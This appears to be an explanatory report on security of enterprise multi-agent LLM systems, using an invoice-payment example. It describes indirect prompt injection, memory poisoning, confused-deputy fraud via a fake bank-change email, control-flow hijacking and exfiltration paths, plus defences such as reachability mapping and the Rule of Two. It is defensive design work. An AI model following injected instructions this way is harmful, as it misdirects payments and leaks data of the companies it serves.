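# Multi-agent AI systems with shared state and external tools: enterprise use and security

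## The parts of the system: agents, shared state, tools and untrusted input

A multi-agent AI system is software in which two or more language-model agents work on parts of one task and affect each other's results. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model plus the software that runs it in a loop and lets it choose the next step and call tools, for example to query a database, open a web page or make a payment. Businesses build these systems for jobs like refunds and purchasing, which draw on several sources of data and end in an action. The security problem is that some of the text the agents read comes from people the company has no reason to trust, and some of the tools take actions that are hard to undo.

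*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines these systems by the interaction between agents, regardless of the number of models. Four agents running on the same model with different instructions still form a multi-agent system, because the output of one can change what another does. The definition excludes a single agent that plans, drafts and criticises its own draft.

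### How a model receives text and calls a tool

A model keeps no memory between calls. For each step, the software sends the model all the text it should consider. The context window is the maximum amount of text that fits in one call, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Ordinary code decides what goes into the context window. It usually builds a list of messages, each labeled by role: a system message with the developer's standing instructions, user messages with requests, the model's own earlier replies, and the results of tools. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, says in its documentation that its chat models take such a list. The code may also add documents. In its guide to connecting agents with business software, Salesforce describes a standard pattern in which the agent fetches relevant documents from a company store and adds them to the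 window before it answers.

The developer gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters, which the software places in the context window. The model can reply with ordinary text or with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The software parses the request and runs the matching code, using credentials that may never enter the context window. It then adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. This loop usually ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

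The model chooses an action, and ordinary code carries it out. The model picks a tool by its description, so Salesforce tells developers to describe what an action achieves in business terms and leave out technical names. The model infers the parameters from whatever text is in its context. Salesforce also tells developers to check each parameter's type, format and range before the action runs. Those checks catch malformed or out-of-range values, but they don't catch a well-formed bank account number that belongs to the wrong person.

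Before the model processes the list of messages, the software flattens it into a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each message begins and ends, and models are trained to give the developer's instructions more weight than the text of a web page. But this is a learned tendency, and any token in the context window can still influence the tokens that follow. A database can take a query and the values to look up through separate channels, so the values never run as commands, but a language model has no such separation.

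Anyone who can write the data can therefore try to insert instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker types into the system's own interface, for instance to persuade a support agent to ignore its rules. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read later, such as a document, a search result or a tool's response, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* that the agent's standing instructions can stay intact throughout. An indirect attacker needs no account on the system and may need only an email address to write to.

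Untrusted input is any text or data that someone outside the system's trusted users could have written or altered. This includes an invoice from a supplier, even an honest one, and any field in the company's own database that suppliers fill in through a web form.

### Who decides which agent acts next

The orchestrator decides which agent acts next and what task that agent gets. The orchestrator can be an agent or a plain program, and designs differ mainly in how much of the decision a model makes.

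Microsoft used to maintain two frameworks, AutoGen for experimental multi-agent designs and Semantic Kernel for enterprise software. On 3 April 2026, it released version 1.0 of Microsoft Agent Framework, which unifies the two (Microsoft, 2026). The older frameworks now get only security patches and bug fixes. Microsoft's documentation lists five built-in orchestration patterns: sequential, concurrent, handoff (agents pass control to each other), group chat, and Magentic (a manager agent directs specialists). All five were stable in both Python and .NET by July, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

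In a fixed pipeline, the developer writes the order of the agents into the code, and each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. A model's output can still determine which branch the pipeline takes. Microsoft's *Unlocking Enterprise AI Complexity* (2025) shows a workflow in which a reviewing agent judges a draft and a short function, written in ordinary code, checks the model's result. If the result is "Yes", the function sends the draft on towards publication. Otherwise, it sends the draft to a different step.

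A supervisor with specialists leaves far more to be decided during the run. In Magentic, the developer supplies a goal, a manager agent and a set of specialists. The manager writes a plan, assigns work, checks progress after each round and replans if the team stalls. The Magentic announcement describes everything between goal and answer as "the manager's call". In Microsoft's example, the developer caps the run at ten rounds, three stalls and two resets, which limits how long the team can run but not which specialist gets which task.

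In a group chat, all the agents contribute to one conversation, and a manager picks the next speaker, either in rotation or by asking a model. The sample code in Microsoft's *Group Chat*, written for AutoGen, has a writer, an illustrator and an editor produce an illustrated poem. The chat ends when a message from the editor contains the string "APPROVE" anywhere, so "I cannot APPROVE this" would also end it. This is a toy program, but business systems can have the same weakness when their code treats free text as a decision.

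Some systems also start new agents while they run. LangGraph offers a limited version of this through its Send feature. One step produces a list, and the framework starts one worker per item, each with its own input. The developer chooses the kind of worker in advance, but the number of workers depends on the data. Yang and colleagues also discuss self-spawning systems, in which the set of participants changes during a run. The designer of such a system must decide what trust a new agent inherits, and a claim like "safe if fewer than a third of the agents are hostile" means little without a definition of what counts as an agent.

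### Where agents keep shared state

Shared state is any store that more than one agent reads or writes. In LangGraph, it is a typed object made up of named slots, called channels. The developer declares each channel and its type, such as a number or a list of messages. Each step in the graph reads the state and returns updates. By default, a new value replaces the old one in the current state, but the developer can attach a merging function, called a reducer, which might instead append the new value to a list. If an agent appends a false statement to a list that already contains the true one, later agents read both.

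Type checks catch values of the wrong type, but they don't check which agent wrote a value. According to LangChain's documentation, any step can write to any channel in the graph's state, including channels outside its declared inputs. If a developer creates a channel called "approved" for a reviewing agent, the framework will by default also accept a "yes" from any other agent.

AutoGen's group chat uses the conversation as the shared state. In Microsoft's sample, each agent keeps a copy of the history and adds every message that the others publish. The *GroupChat* documentation for AG2, a project that grew out of AutoGen, describes the same arrangement, with a manager that broadcasts each message to the other agents. Microsoft's sample labels each agent's published text as a user message, the same role it gives the human's request. A separate field records which agent wrote the text, but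 the editor agent's model still receives the writer agent's output in the role that models are trained to treat as a source of requests.

A shared memory database keeps its contents after a conversation ends. Version 1.0 of Microsoft Agent Framework can store conversation history, named values and text for retrieval by meaning, and developers can choose among databases such as Redis, Neo4j and Mem0. *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Taylor, 2026) walks through an agent that connects to a memory store separate from any single conversation. To retrieve text by meaning, the system turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and returns the entries closest to the question. Unless the developer adds a filter, it returns matching entries regardless of who wrote them.

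Files are the form of shared state that designers most easily overlook. Microsoft's Agent Harness add-on, which was in preview when version 1.0 came out, gives agents access to a command line and the file system. Two agents that can open the same folder share state through it, even if the design diagram shows no connection between them.

Memory poisoning means placing false or hostile content in any such store so that it affects later decisions. How long the danger lasts depends on the store. A state object may disappear at the end of a run, but a memory database can return the same entry months later.

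### Two common protocols: MCP and A2A

Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) describes its purpose as connecting AI applications to tools, data and services. A company wraps a system, such as its accounts database, in an MCP server. An agent can then fetch the server's list of tools and their descriptions, and call the tools without custom code for that database. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the protocol's fifth specification release, which makes its core stateless. Every call now has to carry its own complete context, whereas earlier versions relied on a lasting session between client and server (PPC Land, 2026). Only the connection is stateless, so chat histories, memory databases and files persist as before.

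Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers delegation from one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the final 1.0 specification to 12 March 2026 and describes how delegation works. An agent publishes a card that states what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent sends it a message, the work becomes a task with a status, and the result comes back as an artifact. The calling agent can see the card and the task's progress, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A company that delegates work this way therefore can't inspect what the other agent has been reading. Both protocols have been under the Agentic AI Foundation since August 2026.

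### The running example: an invoice system

Suppose a company handles supplier invoices with four agents. Reader opens supplier emails and web pages. Records queries the company database. Reviewer has no tools and approves or rejects each invoice. Payer calls the payment service and sends email. A plain program runs them in that order. All four write free text to one shared state, a list that grows by one entry at each step. The program puts the whole list into the next agent's context window.

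One morning a real supplier, Marlow Print, sends an honest invoice with a link to its delivery-tracking page.

| Step | Entry it adds to the shared state |
|---|---|
| An employee starts the task | "Process today's invoice from Marlow Print." |
| Reader opens the email and the tracking page | "Invoice 2291, €4,180 for 2,000 brochures, purchase order 7734. Pay to account 55300417. The supplier's tracking page shows delivery on 3 November." |
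| Records queries the database | "Order 7734 is open for €4,180. The warehouse logged 2,000 brochures on 3 November. The account on file for Marlow Print is 55300417. No earlier payment for invoice 2291." |
| Reviewer compares the entries | "Approved. Amount, order and delivery match." |
| Payer calls the payment service, then sends an email | "Paid €4,180 to account 55300417, reference P-88120. Confirmation is on its way to the supplier." |

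The run succeeded, but its result doesn't show where Payer's model got the account number it filled in. The number appeared twice in the state, once from the supplier's email and once from the company's database, and the two copies matched. A test that used only genuine invoices would pass whichever copy Payer used.

This system keeps no provenance, which is a record of where a piece of data came from and what has influenced it. Reader's whole job is to turn text from outsiders into notes from a fellow agent, so adding the author's name to each entry would help only a little. A supplier could still have dictated an entry that carries Reader's name.

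Real experiments use much the same layout. Safin and colleagues built a LangGraph pipeline with a Supervisor, a Researcher that retrieves documents, a Validator that approves or refuses, and an Executor that changes a database of email records. The Supervisor passes control along in a fixed order without calling a model, and all four components communicate through one typed state object. The Researcher, Validator and Executor correspond closely to the Reader, Reviewer and Payer.

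### Authority and the confused deputy

Authority is what a component is able and permitted to do through its tools, its credentials and its right to delegate. Yang and colleagues also include budgets and control over routing. In the invoice system, only Payer can move money. Reviewer has no credentials, but it has a kind of authority because Payer acts on its approval.

This design separates the agent that deals with strangers from the agent that makes payments, but it has a weakness that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. In his example, a compiler, which is a program that translates other programs, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that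 file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the records. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a component that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

Payer is a deputy in this sense. Suppose a fake supplier email leads Reader to write that Marlow Print has changed banks, and Payer sends the money to the new account. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password. The payment service confirms that Payer may make payments, but nothing checks whether someone entitled to change the supplier's bank details asked for the change. Safin and colleagues apply Hardy's idea to agent pipelines in which a low-privilege agent forwards a forged message and a high-privilege agent accepts it as legitimate. If anything, Payer is easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, which had one exposed field, the file name, whereas any sentence in the shared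 state might sway Payer.

A policy check is a rule that ordinary code applies, outside any language model, to allow or refuse an action. An example is "Pay only the account on file for this supplier", provided that the code looks up the account itself rather than taking it from the shared state.

Injected content can also target the orchestrator. In control-flow hijacking, it changes which agents run, their order or their tasks, for example by causing a manager agent to skip review of an urgent invoice. The invoice system uses a plain program that always runs Reviewer before Payer, so an attacker can change little this way. An attacker could change much more if a Magentic-style manager chose which agents to run.

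### What an attack can damage, and how studies count it

Security engineers usually sort harm under confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means information reaches only the people entitled to it. Records can look up what the company pays Marlow Print's competitors, and Payer can send email to outsiders. If an injected request puts a competitor's prices into the shared state and then into a confirmation email, confidentiality has failed even if every payment was correct.

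Integrity means that data and actions are correct and that only authorised parties can change them. Here, it means that the right supplier is paid the right amount once, after an approval that actually came from Reviewer. A payment can be duplicated even without an attacker. If the connection drops after the payment goes through but before Payer writes its entry, the software retries the step and may pay again. Dresher (2026), in *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production*, describes the same problem with a support ticket and observes that the chat history shows what the user asked for but not whether the work finished. LangGraph also reruns an interrupted step from the beginning, repeating any outside effects that came before the interruption. The usual remedy is to make the action idempotent, meaning that a repeat has no further effect. In Salesforce's refund example, a second call with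 the same order number returns the existing transaction instead of issuing a new refund.

Availability means that the system does its work when people need it. An attacker can harm availability without gaining any money, by causing the agents to refuse legitimate tasks or by keeping them busy. When Safin and colleagues planted a forged approval in a retrieved document, the Validator never approved an unsafe task because of it, but refused roughly half of the legitimate ones. Agents can also get stuck in endless loops. Since version 1.1.4, LangGraph has by default stopped a run after 10,007 rounds, but the model calls may have cost a lot by then.

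Published studies measure attacks in ways that aren't directly comparable. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated success condition, which varies between studies. One study might count an attack on the invoice system as successful once Reviewer writes "Approved", and another only once money has left the bank, so the same system could have a rate of 80% in the first and 5% in the second. Safin and colleagues report a narrower measure, the unsafe action rate, which is the share of tasks the system should refuse but carries out anyway. Their test set has 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, so six unsafe actions would make a rate of 25%. A low figure could mean either that the agents resisted the attack or that something downstream blocked the action after they fell for it.

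## How common the architecture is and why companies choose it

Agents are now common in large companies. It is much harder to tell how many of those companies run several agents on shared state, because most surveys measure only the use of agents in general.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the consulting firm McKinsey's latest annual survey. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Part of this scaling is in software development, where 31% of the larger organisations are scaling coding agents, which have little in common with a system that pays invoices.

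LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* gives a higher figure. Of its 1,340 respondents in late 2025, 57% had agents in production. But LangChain sells tools for building agents, 63% of respondents worked in technology, and about half were at firms with fewer than 100 employees. Neither survey's headline figure distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent systems.

The most direct figure on multi-agent use comes from a vendor's data on its own product. Databricks' *State of AI Agents*, which draws on usage data from more than 20,000 organisations on the company's data platform, reports that multi-agent workflows grew 327% in four months, to a little more than four times the starting level. The figure appears to rest on Supervisor Agent, a feature for coordinating agents and tools. Databricks launched it in July 2025 and the data end in October, so the starting level was probably tiny. Databricks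 gives no customer count beside the growth figure, which therefore doesn't show how common multi-agent workflows are. Growth of 327% could mean a rise from 100 customers to 427, about 2% of the 20,000 organisations, or from 2,000 to 8,540, about 43%.

The figure shows that customers took up the feature quickly once they had it. By October it made up 37% of the use of Agent Bricks, the company's product for building agents. The figure can't show how many companies run such systems, whether the systems do real work, or whether some customers had just switched from software they had written themselves. According to the same report, 19% of organisations had deployed any agents, mostly to a limited extent, a number that seems to come from a separate MIT Technology Review report. The two numbers can both be right, because use can easily grow fast from a small base.

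Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* also suggests that multi-agent systems are a minority. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, analyzed data from more than a thousand customers up to March 2026. In 59% of requests to agentic applications, the application made only one service call, and in 18% it made three or more. The analysts conclude that most agents are still monoliths, meaning they run as one program. But a service isn't the same as an agent. All four agents in the invoice system could run inside one service, and a single agent could call three services, so the figures could understate or overstate multi-agent use.

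None of these sources measures how common shared state is. The closest figure is Datadog's for the use of agent frameworks, which it defines as libraries that manage agent state, tool execution and control flow. The share of organisations using one rose from about 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. But that share can include organisations that use a framework to run a single agent, and it would miss those that built their own system in which agents share an ordinary database.

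### What deployed systems look like

The best evidence on how companies build agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main analysis covers the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. They found participants largely through their own professional networks and agent-focused events. Every survey question was optional, so some percentages are based on fewer than 30 answers.

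Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows with predefined steps. In one team's insurance system, the agent completes each step on its own but follows a sequence set by the developers: it looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let an agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach live systems. Most deployed systems in the survey also had limited autonomy, with 68% running at most ten steps before a person intervened and 47% running fewer than five.

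Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their agent software in-house, whereas 61% of the surveyed deployments used a framework. The two samples differ, and the interviewed teams came mostly from mature companies. Two teams had started with a framework but replaced it before going into production because they wanted fewer dependencies on outside code.

Of the surveyed systems, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data, and 59% used more than one model. The second figure is not a count of multi-agent systems. Teams also combine models for mundane reasons, such as sending simple work to a cheaper model or keeping an old one because an upgrade broke their prompts.

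Tools, confidential data and a fixed sequence of model-driven steps are all common in business systems. It is probably still unusual for a manager model to direct a team of agents, as in Microsoft's Magentic pattern.

### Why companies divide the work

Companies mostly adopt agents to save time. When Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners about deployed systems, 80% named higher productivity as a reason, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and only 12% named lower risk. The reasons for using several agents instead of one have more to do with how companies are organised and where language models struggle.

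A business process usually has roles before anyone automates it. For example, one employee receives the invoice, another checks it against the order, and a third releases the money. The interviewed teams often turned existing processes like this into agent workflows. However, giving agents the same roles doesn't reproduce the controls. The invoice system's Reviewer can't phone the supplier as a human reviewer could, because it can only read what other agents wrote.

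Companies may also choose separate agents because different departments own the systems involved. If purchasing runs the order database and finance runs the payment service, each may prefer to maintain its own agent, with its own credentials and release schedule, rather than give one program access to both. This motive is plausible, but none of the surveys measures how often it determines the choice of architecture.

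The largest context windows now hold as many as two million tokens, according to Datadog, and most teams don't come close to filling theirs. But a model can get worse long before its window is full, which is one technical reason to split work among several agents. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite an older test by Modarressi and colleagues in which eleven of thirteen models scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did with short contexts. A separate agent starts with an almost empty window and reads only what its own step needs.

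Agents can also work at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that the time for complex queries fell by up to 90% after engineers let three to five agents search at once and let each use several tools in parallel. Many businesses don't need the speed. Two thirds of the deployed systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues could take minutes or longer to respond, and some of the interviewed teams run requests in overnight batches.

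Vendors have also made the design easy to choose. Microsoft's orchestration patterns are built in, and Supervisor Agent became the most used part of Agent Bricks within four months of its launch. Some Supervisor Agent customers needed several agents, and others presumably chose them because they were readily available.

### When several agents do better than one

In 2025, Anthropic reported one of the larger gains, for the research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the research, starts subagents that search in parallel, and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The lead agent could divide this task among the subagents, while the single agent searched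 slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The multi-agent system probably also used far more tokens. By the company's own figures, agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Some of the 90.2% may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

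Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed that difference by giving one agent and five multi-agent designs the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. The questions required combining several facts. Across three model families, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

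They also offer a mathematical reason. Call the correct answer Y, the full context C, and the messages that agents pass to each other M. If the agents write M using only what is in C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can lose the one fact that matters, but it can't add a fact that wasn't there. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its whole context. When it doesn't, a good summary can be more useful to a model than the full text.

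Anchan and Sen describe splitting a task among agents as a trade-off. As a task goes on, a single agent's context fills up and each further step becomes more likely to fail. Passing the work to a fresh agent resets the context, but some information may get lost in the handoff. Splitting the task is worthwhile once the failures it avoids outweigh the losses from the handoffs.

They illustrate this with invented numbers for an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions. An agent that keeps everything in its context fails on 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th, and each handoff has about a 2% chance of failing. At those rates, one agent would almost never finish 100 transactions without an error, while a chain of twenty agents handling five each would do so about 16% of the time. In a real test on a similar task, they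 measured errors from accumulated context and from handoffs separately, and predicted that splitting the work would be more reliable beyond about ten steps. It was more reliable at 20, 50 and 100 steps. They tested only one model and nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the crossover point remains a prediction.

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT made a much broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), running 260 combinations of model, design and task with matched computing budgets. The table shows two of their four multi-agent designs, one in which an orchestrator coordinates the other agents and one in which the agents work without communicating and the software joins their answers. The changes are relative, so +81% means a rise from 35% to 63%.

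| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |
| Routine office work | 63% | −1% | −11% |

Across all the tasks and multi-agent designs, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis gained because agents could study the news, the company's filings and its operations separately. The Minecraft tasks require a few steps in strict order, and the orchestrator assigned unnecessary jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

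Kim and colleagues propose that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to hurt. Their own results show that this threshold is rough. An orchestrator cut success by 19% on command-line tasks, even though these fall below the threshold. Office work lies above it, yet a design in which agents talk directly to each other gained 6%. The full statistical model is a better guide to design. It picked the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, though it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. It is also based on language models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the threshold holds for newer models, extra agents should help on fewer tasks as single agents improve.

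The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator holds this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, so they don't show that an orchestrator is a strong safeguard against failed tasks. Multi-agent systems failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Performance also depends on who divides the work among the agents. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that design multi-agent systems automatically. They compared these with a simple method, asking one model the same question five times and taking the majority answer. The simple method usually performed better, often at less than a tenth of the cost, although the automatic systems did gain on hard mathematics with the stronger models.

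They then wrote a task that suits several agents, in which a system must search long tables of share prices and work out when each investor could reach a profit target. The automatic systems still lost, but a system the researchers designed by hand raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%. One agent parsed the problem, others extracted prices and did the calculations for each investor in parallel, and ordinary code assigned the work and picked the winner. The same design helped the weaker GPT-4o much less.

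Adding agents to a team improves efficiency only up to a point. In app-building tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. Total token use kept rising beyond that point, so a team of eight did not minimize the tokens used for the whole job.

### Why companies often check inputs lightly

None of the surveys measures how carefully companies check what their agents read, so the evidence is indirect. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put output quality ahead of security and relied on restrictions to keep their systems safe. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, three ran them in sandboxes or simulations, and one put a layer of its own code between the agent and the production tools. Another team gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but found that the agent could get around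 them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

These priorities make sense early in a project, since companies won't deploy an agent that is often wrong. In the survey by LangChain, about a third of respondents named quality as the main barrier to production. Security came second at companies with more than 2,000 employees, where 25% named it. About half of the deployed systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues served the company's own employees, who are less likely than outsiders to attack them. An engineer who reads a proposed fix before applying it will catch many mistakes, whatever caused them.

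But an honest employee can still start a task that reads untrusted input, as in the invoice system. An agent with read-only access can also leak the private records it sees if it reads an outsider's text and can send its answer somewhere the outsider can read.

Companies also loosen these restrictions as they come to trust a system. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents either let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated test results alone or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% in July, and the drop may partly reflect who answered. Even at 56%, many companies are removing, or plan to remove, the human review that made light input checks tolerable. A team that does this should check which risks that review was covering.

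### Choosing between one agent, a fixed workflow and several agents

It makes sense to try one agent first, because it is usually the cheapest design and provides a baseline for comparing other designs. The designer can run it on real examples and record its success rate, cost and reasons for failure. If it fails because a tool is missing or an instruction is ambiguous, adding agents won't help.

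If the steps are known in advance, their order should be set in code. A fixed workflow like this can call one model several times or use several agents, and it is easier to test because the steps follow the same order in every run. Ordinary code should also handle anything it can do exactly, such as comparing two amounts. The hand-designed system in the share-price experiment worked this way, as do most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied.

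Letting a model decide which agents to run is worth considering when nobody can predict the steps, as in open-ended research. Anthropic recommends several agents for valuable tasks that divide into parallel parts, exceed one context window or involve many complex tools. It advises against them where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. The best place to split a task is where little information has to pass between agents. A fair test compares the multi-agent system with a single agent that has the same budget, since otherwise it may only show that spending more helps.

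Security can be a good reason to split work between agents even when performance alone would not be. Keeping Reader away from the payment credentials may justify some loss of accuracy, provided that Payer doesn't simply act on whatever Reader writes.

In the invoice system, each invoice takes only a few steps, which always run in the same sequence and mostly depend on the one before. The performance evidence doesn't justify using four agents here, let alone a manager agent to direct them. One agent could extract the details from the email, and a program could look up the order, compare the amounts and pay. The company might still want Reviewer for cases that are hard to write rules for, such as when a supplier sends a long email explaining why only 1,800 of the 2,000 brochures arrived. If it wanted to reconcile a whole year of invoices from Marlow Print in one run, dividing them into batches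 for separate agents would probably become worthwhile.

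## How to trace which inputs can reach which actions

A security review of a multi-agent system should start by mapping which inputs can influence which actions. Designers can't place filters, approvals and permissions well without knowing which outside text could steer which tool. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), likewise recommends mapping an agent system's workflows to find the points that attackers could exploit.

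### Drawing the map

The mapping takes four steps:

1. List every agent, every store of shared state, every outside source of text and every tool.
2. For each store, record which components can read it and which can write to it. For each tool, record which credentials it uses and for whom it acts.
3. Draw an arrow from one item to another wherever content or authority can pass between them.
4. Mark the untrusted sources and the consequential tools, meaning those that could do real harm if an attacker steered them. Then follow the arrows from each source and note which consequential tools they lead to.

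It is worth recording whom a tool acts for because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorised.

The arrows should show what the software permits, even where the developer intended something narrower. In LangGraph, for example, a channel meant for Reviewer's approval needs an arrow from every agent unless code blocks the other agents from writing to it.

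For the invoice system, the record is short:

| Agent | Reads | Writes to | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Shared list, supplier emails, web pages | Shared list | Mailbox |
| Records | Shared list, company database | Shared list | Database |
| Reviewer | Shared list | Shared list | None |
| Payer | Shared list, replies from the payment service | Shared list | Payment service, outgoing email |

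The result is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. One point is reachable from another if you can get to it by following the arrows forward. You can find everything reachable from a source by marking the source, then marking every point that an arrow leads to from a marked point, and repeating until there is nothing new to mark. This takes a few minutes on paper for a small system, and a program can do it for a large one.

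### Six paths in the invoice system

The invoice system has two obvious untrusted sources, supplier emails and web pages. It has three consequential tools: the payment service, outgoing email and the database query. The database query counts as consequential because it can pull a competitor's prices into the shared list, where Payer can email them out. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 possible paths from a source to a tool.

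All six paths from the two inputs to the three tools are open. Arrows lead from supplier email to Reader and from Reader to the shared list. Every later agent reads the whole list, so arrows lead from it to Records, Reviewer and Payer. Arrows also lead from Records and Payer to the tools. Text from a web page enters through Reader too and follows the same route.

An open path means that an attacker's text can enter the context of a model that controls the tool. The designer can't tell from the path how often the model will follow instructions in that text.

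If suppliers can edit their own contact details through a web form, the database also contains untrusted text, which raises the count to three sources and nine paths. Reader's web access could also change the count, because Reader can send data out by putting it in a web address. This is fairly harmless while Reader runs first, because the list then holds only the employee's request. If the company later had Reader run again after Records, for example to recheck a delivery date, Reader could leak what Records had found.

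Now suppose that Reader may pass on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and that ordinary code rejects any field that isn't a number. Free text written by an attacker in an email or on a web page then can't reach any of the three tools. A false amount still can, so if a supplier billed €41,800 for the brochures, that figure would reach Payer. However, a program can compare the amount with the €4,180 on the order, whereas it can't reliably judge whether a paragraph of text is meant to manipulate a model. Reader no longer passes on a bank account number, so the payment has to use the one on file.

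The code that checks the fields is essential because Reader is a model that has just read a possibly hostile email, and it may not follow an instruction to output only numbers. If the "invoice number" field accepts arbitrary text, all six paths stay open. Three paths also start at the database and bypass Reader if suppliers can write to it.

Sometimes Reviewer needs to read the text itself, as when a supplier's email explains why only 1,800 of the 2,000 brochures arrived. The company could show Reviewer that email but let it output only "yes" or "no". An attacker might still trick Reviewer into a wrong "yes", but couldn't use Reviewer to send Payer an account number or an instruction.

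### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Reviewers can spot many dangerous designs with two short rules before drawing a full map. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it out. Willison says vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route used to send data out, but there are many others, such as requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

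The trifecta is about stolen data. It doesn't cover a fake email about a new bank account, which can cause a wrong payment without anyone seeing anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

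A payment changes state, so the rule covers payment fraud. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context window, Meta says the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta offers the rule for use until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

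Here is the rule applied to each agent in the invoice system, counting only the agent's own sources and tools:

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive systems or data | Changes state or communicates out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Yes | No | Yes, through web requests | Passes |
| Records | No | Yes | No | Passes |
| Reviewer | No | No | No | Passes |
| Payer | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |

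Reader passes only if the email for the current invoice is the only one it can open. If it had access to the whole mailbox, it could read other suppliers' quotes and would have all three properties by itself. Strictly speaking, adding an entry to the shared list also changes state, but every agent would still pass if we counted it.

The "No" for Payer under untrusted input is wrong. Payer never opens an email, but it reads the shared list, which includes whatever Reader copied from emails. Once the list counts as an input, Payer has all three properties. Giving Payer a fresh context window doesn't help, because the program loads the old list into it.

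### When every agent passes and the team fails

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a check for this problem and tested it on a similar accounts-payable team of five agents. An email agent reads supplier mail, an invoice agent compares invoices with the company's records, an approval agent approves payments, and a payment agent makes them. A coordinator assigns the work and can change the bank accounts on file for suppliers.

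The check draws an arrow from agent x to agent y if x can hand y a message, or if x can write to a tool that y reads. It then finds R(U), the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P), the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the Rule of Two if any agent in both sets can change state or send something out. In symbols, where F(a) stands for the functions agent a can call and C for functions that change state or send something out, the condition is:

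∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) contains a function of type C.

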